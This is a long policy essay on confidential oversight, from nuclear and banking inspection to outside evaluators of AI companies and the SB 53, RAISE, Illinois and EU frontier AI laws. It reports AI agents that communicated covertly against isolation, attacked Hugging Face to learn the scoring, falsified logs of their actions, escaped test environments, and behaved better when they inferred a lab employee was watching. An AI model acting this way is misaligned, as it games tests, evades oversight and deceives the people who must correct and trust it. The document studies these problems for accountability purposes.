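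Secrecy fits this explanation well because an executive may accept a harsh report from people who want him to improve, but fight it if journalists and opponents of nuclear power will read it too. Inspectors on loan can criticise a manager without publicly ending his career. Secrecy keeps the findings from people outside the industry, but the executive can still feel shame because he will care what 25 other chief executives think of him.

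American reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the oil spill commission reported that workers' exposure to radiation had fallen greatly. The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped.

Critics reply that nobody outside the industry can check this. The fall in shutdowns is public, but outsiders cannot tell how much INPO contributed to it. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead credits protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that owners had still not made, across at least 62 plants. Some of the improvements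 dated from before INPO existed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. If INPO published its evaluations, outsiders could test these criticisms. They could see, for example, whether INPO's teams noticed the acid at Davis-Besse, which they must have visited while the hole was growing, and whether plants with bad grades later had more trouble.

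Peach Bottom provides some support for both sides. Rees's explanation accounts for the effort other companies put into the plant's recovery. The critics can point out that the most famous story about INPO's power became less impressive when the confidential letter came out. My guess that INPO helped rests mainly on indirect evidence, namely its staff, its methods and the industry's strong incentive to avoid another accident.

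### What bank examiners knew in 2023

One reason bank regulators keep bad ratings confidential is that publishing them may lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiner was trying to prevent. This concern hardly applies to aircraft or reactors, because publishing a reactor's bad rating does not cause a meltdown.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own supervision, along with many of the examination documents. When the bank failed, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. In late 2021, examiners had identified several weaknesses in how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits. They lowered their opinion of its management in 2022 but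 did not make the bank fix the problems in time.

Publishing these findings in 2022 might have led customers to spread their deposits sooner or frightened them into an earlier run, and nobody can tell which. The bank's published accounts already showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds, nearly as much as its total capital, yet most depositors took no notice until March 2023. Publishing the examiners' ratings would not have warned depositors early either, because the examiners rated the bank satisfactory overall until the middle of 2022.

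Secrecy did conceal the delay from legislators and outside experts, who could not ask why Silicon Valley Bank had so many open findings because they did not know about them. California's banking regulator, which also examined the bank, later admitted that it too had been slow to make the bank act. Signature Bank in New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and its federal examiners also faulted their own work. They had repeatedly criticised Signature's managers, but were short of staff and often late with their conclusions.

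A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing every quarter, without naming any bank, how many serious findings were still open and how long the oldest had been open. A rise in overdue findings would embarrass the regulator but would not show depositors which banks to withdraw their money from.

### When secrecy has served safety

Confidentiality has worked best when another party sees the full findings, someone can impose consequences, and the public eventually reads the conclusions. A handful of cases show what happens when one of these conditions is missing, but they are too few to prove the pattern, and no experiment has tested it.

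| Arrangement | Who else learns the findings | Who can act on them | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | The FAA, without names | The FAA can change procedures | Many of the reports, without names |
| Accident investigation | Investigators from other countries involved | Aviation regulators | The final report |
| INPO inspections | The insurer; the NRC, if problems are serious | The insurer, other companies and the NRC | Almost nothing |
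| Bank examinations | Other bank regulators | The regulators themselves | Reviews of some failed banks |

When a regulator keeps findings confidential, the other organization that reads them has to have a different job from the regulator's. California's regulator saw much of what the Federal Reserve saw at Silicon Valley Bank, but it had the same responsibilities and was also slow to act. NASA and the FAA watch for different things. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, decided for itself who could read its experts' doubts about the reactor near Detroit.

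Consequences matter because private criticism is easy to ignore. Peach Bottom's managers ignored it for over two years. The oil spill commission also describes a 2004 scheme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let big investment banks assess their own risks. Participation was voluntary, and the agency's chairman abandoned the scheme as "fundamentally flawed" in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. INPO works alongside a regulator that can close plants, and the oil spill commission insisted that an oil industry version do the same.

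Publication can be delayed, but people with something to hide should not set the date. A country that misses the one-year target in Annex 13 must publicly explain the delay. INPO has no target date for publishing its plant evaluations. It could publish them after, say, ten years, with employees' names removed. By then, most of the managers would have moved on and owners would have had time to fix the problems inspectors found. Researchers could then compare INPO's grades with what happened at each plant.

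## How outside evaluators work with AI companies today

In late 2026, most outside testing of frontier models still depends on agreements that the developer could have refused, so an evaluator who wants to test future models has to stay on reasonable terms with the company. A nuclear company that left INPO would have put its insurance at risk, but AI developers face no comparable risk when they turn outside evaluators away.

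### Testing before a release

Most commonly, a developer gives an evaluator temporary access to a model shortly before release. The evaluator tries to get the model to do something dangerous, and the developer describes the results in its system card. OpenAI explained its version of this process in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of companies' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the version it planned to launch. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant," and OpenAI decides which findings are relevant.

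The testers that OpenAI named there included METR, Apollo Research and a commercial security firm, Pattern Labs. METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Its standard policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, although it accepts free use of their models.

Apollo Research tests AI models for "scheming," meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Its website promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. A developer that might buy such a product is worth more to Apollo than one that only wants a test, and private factory inspectors tend to be more lenient with clients they can sell other services to. Apollo has published its own rules on conflicts of interest. The public can also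 read about its tests. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists its contribution to the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that Apollo tested for deception and sabotage.

Taxpayers fund CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, but these government institutes also test by agreement with developers. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as an example of the partnership working well. That seems fair, and a developer can comfortably publicise a flaw that it has an opportunity to fix.

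In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had seen its models act beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. It added that such tests sometimes use models with deliberately lowered safeguards, so they do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves. This is reasonable, but a developer that announces an evaluator's finding can also choose which reassurances to include with it.

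### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, an AI safety organisation, to investigate what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them on contract.

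They worked on these terms:

- OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and they answered seven agreed questions. Earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans for fixing the problem were all out of scope.
- They worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.
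- They had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and OpenAI staff answered their questions.
- METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work.

The report included findings unfavorable to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained small falsifications.

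OpenAI published its own account the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators had not seen this account and did not vouch for anything in it, although it drew partly on their work.

The redaction rule gave OpenAI a lot of formal power over the report, but the investigators stated at the start that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. Readers learn much more from that statement than they would from a blacked-out page, though they still have to trust the investigators. Some cuts are visible. The private version for OpenAI contained over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so the investigators paraphrased others.

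Time was a more serious limit. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called much less reliable than human researchers. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concluded that the study was incomplete, and the investigators had already said much the same. The extra visits clearly helped, since the investigators didn't learn until the third that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was the name of an agent.

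Wijk and colleagues also disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their main claims.

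The investigators showed a fair degree of independence on the questions they were allowed to ask. They published embarrassing facts and described the weaknesses of their own work. But an accident investigator such as the NTSB would also ask whether the operator's managers ignored earlier warnings and whether the proposed repairs are adequate, and the investigation's terms excluded most of that. METR has since called for companies to investigate the worst incidents down to their root causes, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or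 faked results.

### The September commitments

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside them to check that they did. Anthropic would give the evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them publish what they found. It could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access."

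In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed two specialists who were sceptical of auditors working inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to talk to staff more than they need a million documents. But he also expects auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise staff they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

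The NRC has the same worry about its resident inspectors, so it moves them after at most seven years. Rotation would address some of Chiodo's concern but would not affect redactions, which Edwards expects companies to decide for commercial and political reasons. Amodei's rule against suppressing unfavourable findings helps only if someone other than Anthropic can judge whether a redacted paragraph was a trade secret.

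Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This delay makes sense for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

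### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence." It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it reveals.
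3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection really work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the reports of the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could matter more than it seems, because directors are at least one step further from the people whose work is in question. Peach Bottom's managers ignored INPO's criticism for over two years, partly because it went mainly to them. But the accord does not specify what the committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

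It also does not settle who may be an auditor. The National Law Review notes that it contains no qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, gives the government no role in choosing auditors, and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers companies' freedom to choose their auditors an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to doubt this, because auditors there reported far more honestly once plants could no longer choose them, although other rules changed at the same time.

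The accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding." The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, but asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and what the punishment could be. A new developer that had never signed would have no promise to break. The president can now dismiss the commission's members at will, so enforcement against a company would depend a good deal on how the White House felt about it. The accord does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

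### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the time of the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had parted with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said in a statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The blogger thezvi quotes both the story and the statement in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

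Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

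Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, and he worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

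OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and that many of its researchers already worked with such organisations without trouble.

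The two accounts overlap more than the angry tone of the dispute suggests. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns, but it does not deny that information given to outsiders was part of the case. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers went beyond what their jobs allowed, and no outsider can judge that without knowing what they shared. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish what they shared, and a company that lets outsiders see its most sensitive systems needs rules about what its staff can pass on.

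The dismissals can still harm evaluations even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators learn a great deal from engineers who volunteer that a test is badly designed or that a log is missing. Other engineers now know that contact with METR featured in a colleague's dismissal, but not what he did wrong, so it is safest for them to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing written rules on what employees may tell an approved evaluator and promising not to discipline anyone who follows them. The FAA made a similar promise to pilots who report their mistakes to NASA.

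### OpenAI's November contracts

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can talk to |
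| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks; it cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

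The assessors get more access than evaluators usually do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. METR sets its own priorities within the one training run it is assessing, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

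OpenAI gives its embedded assessors less access than Altman promised in September. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

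OpenAI has linked the programme to the White House accord rather than to Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says the programme may well satisfy the accord, which calls only for an outside check on whether controls work. He also points out that none of the four assessors will examine whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, the part of an audit that model testing cannot replace.

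#### Talking to employees

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this does little for an employee who wants to report something her managers would like to keep quiet, because the assessor has to know whom to ask. At Peach Bottom, the NRC learned about the sleeping operators from contractors who had complained to managers without result. Under Apollo's terms, the NRC would have had to involve the company before discussing with the contractors what they had seen.

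Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and makes a refusal somewhat embarrassing. It seems a sensible compromise for claims that Apollo can check in the records, but it works less well for things people only said aloud, because there is no record to check.

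#### What the public will see

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

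Transluce has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in more detail. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen each of them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the content of its report, subject to redactions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

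The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend than the redactions, because it means readers may learn least about the most capable models. METR's report could discuss an internal model involved in the Hugging Face incident. But if Transluce finds that a similar model deceives its developers, only the committee will know. OpenAI may want to keep competitors from learning what an unreleased model can do, but it could do that by removing details case by case.

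Transluce has only six weeks to understand a company whose systems change constantly, whereas a new resident inspector needs many months to learn a nuclear plant. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. If OpenAI widens access for that assessment, the November terms will look like a cautious start. Otherwise, Korbak's interpretation will be hard to dispute.

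Goodfire acts more as a consultant than an auditor, since its main readers are the OpenAI researchers whose work it helps to improve. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than an audit would, but it should not count as an independent check on them.

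### Pressure to keep access

Refusing a developer's money removes only one reason for leniency. In the auditor's inequality, V is the value of a client to the auditor, and it can be large for a nonprofit evaluator even if the developer pays nothing. Few developers have frontier models to study, so an evaluator who loses access to one developer's models loses the subject of her research, and probably some of her influence and donations too.

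Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. "So what are you avoiding saying," she asked, in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

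None of this proves that an evaluator has suppressed a finding. The most specific evidence, a footnote in METR's incident report, describes an effect on wording and redactions, not on conclusions. But readers cannot see what an evaluator chose to leave out, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards of independence. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They asked developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as its own safety staff.

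OpenAI's November programme gives outside evaluators some independence. It admits four groups, and its protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. However, the assessors don't have full editorial control, and their access varies between groups and falls well short of what employees have. A developer that can offer each evaluator different terms can reward the agreeable ones. If all evaluators had a right to the same access, a developer could not quietly give a critic less, and excluding one while the others stayed would be easy to notice.

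Such differences would be easier to spot if evaluators reported their terms in a common way. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators report against the same standard, readers could compare their independence. Later evaluators can also cite the published terms when negotiating their own, although publishing terms does not improve them.

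Some problems with testing from the inside would remain even under better terms. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who they infer the user is, and that they tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An embedded evaluator whom the model takes for an employee may therefore see somewhat better behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

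## What the law requires of AI developers and their auditors

Among the main laws on frontier AI, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in January 2028. California, New York and the EU rely mainly on what developers report about their own safety work. No law required OpenAI to accept any of its four embedded assessors.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

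*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers. A frontier developer below that revenue threshold must still report a serious incident, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

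The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

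Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, so a company that promises only to "consider" testing for bioweapon knowledge is held to much less than one that promises to test before every release. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

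A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released. A small developer's report can contain little more than the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did, unless it committed in its framework to involving them.

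Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly report on incidents containing only anonymised totals.

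Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But nobody outside the company routinely sees that version, so a developer that redacts an embarrassing paragraph by calling it a trade secret is unlikely to be caught.

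The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Violations include missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents, and failure to follow the developer's own framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design on the grounds that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be wrong. SB 53 instead lets companies choose their safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that can guide later laws. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, which must comply with the act, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which administers it.

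The "trust" part of the design is much more developed than the "verify" part. The Office of Emergency Services can read what companies send and pass incident reports to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand an unredacted document. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

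#### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or breaking the act, whether they tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague who has power over them or can address the problem.

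OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, partly over information it said they had mishandled. This list does not include outside evaluators, so SB 53 would not have protected what the researchers told METR. SB 53 might protect Tomek Korbak's internal warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger of that kind. If he sued and showed that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

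### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026. The act applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

The amendment moved New York's RAISE Act closer to SB 53. The amended act defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Large developers must publish safety plans, and the act also calls for transparency reports and incident disclosures. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included.

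New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may pass them on (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and large developers pay assessments to cover the cost of administering the act, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

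The department may be able to make the act more demanding over time, because the text on the New York State Senate's website has a section on rulemaking authority. California's emergency office, by contrast, can make rules under SB 53 only to accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident reports.

### Illinois's SB 315 and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the law's yearly independent audit a significant step beyond California and New York. Most of the rest of the law closely follows California's SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier developer and a critical safety incident. Illinois adopted the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

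The law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and whistleblowers are protected. The requirements for a safety framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit will work like this:

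1. A large developer chooses and pays an auditor with demonstrated competence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read this at its offices, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
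3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report also names the people involved and describes their methods and conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

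Illinois audit reports will therefore be public but incomplete. The state will see no more of them than the public does, since the developer can show officials a redacted version even when they ask for access. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, but no clause requires the developer to provide one. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but she would first need a reason to sue, which might be in the redacted text.

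This is an odd form of tiered disclosure. The regulator normally gets the fullest version because it can keep it confidential and act on it. Legislators may have worried about leaks from a state agency, but they could have reduced that risk by letting a few officials read the full report at the developer's offices, as the auditor does.

The audit is also narrow, covering only compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Suppose a framework says that the company will ask each new model 20 questions about making pathogens. The auditor can establish whether staff asked all 20 and recorded the answers honestly. She need not assess whether those questions would reveal a dangerous model, though a bold auditor could raise this under internal controls or in her recommendations. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so she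 need not check whether the company withheld an incident from the state, unless its framework covers incident reporting.

The Illinois act does little to make lenient auditing less profitable. Developers choose their auditor each year and can switch the next, and no second team repeats any of the work. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report. The bans on financial interests and result-based fees remove some crude conflicts of interest, and publication gives outside experts a chance to notice poor methods. But these rules are much weaker than the package of reforms that reduced false reports in Gujarat.

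### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay." These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them in August 2026.

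The EU AI Act itself requires developers to publish little, mainly a summary of the material used in training. They must also keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can demand. The Commission can test a model or appoint independent experts to do it, but the act does not require regular audits.

Much of the detail on what the AI Act requires is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they are obeying the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and persuade the Commission in some other way that they do.

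Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for suitable evaluators and find none. They publish summaries of frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

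Europe therefore gives the regulator a lot of information and the public little, while Illinois gives both the same redacted report. The European arrangement is better for catching a developer that describes its tests selectively, as long as the AI Office has staff who can read the documents critically. But outsiders cannot tell whether the office has done so. If it raises no concerns publicly, its engineers may have been satisfied, or the Commission may have overruled them.

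### The four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers; extra duties for large ones, defined by revenue | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations |
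| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety plan; transparency reports | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training material; under the code, some summaries of frameworks and model reports |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports | As in California | Incident reports; technical documents on request; under the code, frameworks and model reports |
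| What developers may redact | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Broadly as in California | As in California | Commercial secrets; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No; under the code, outside testing with exceptions |
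| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

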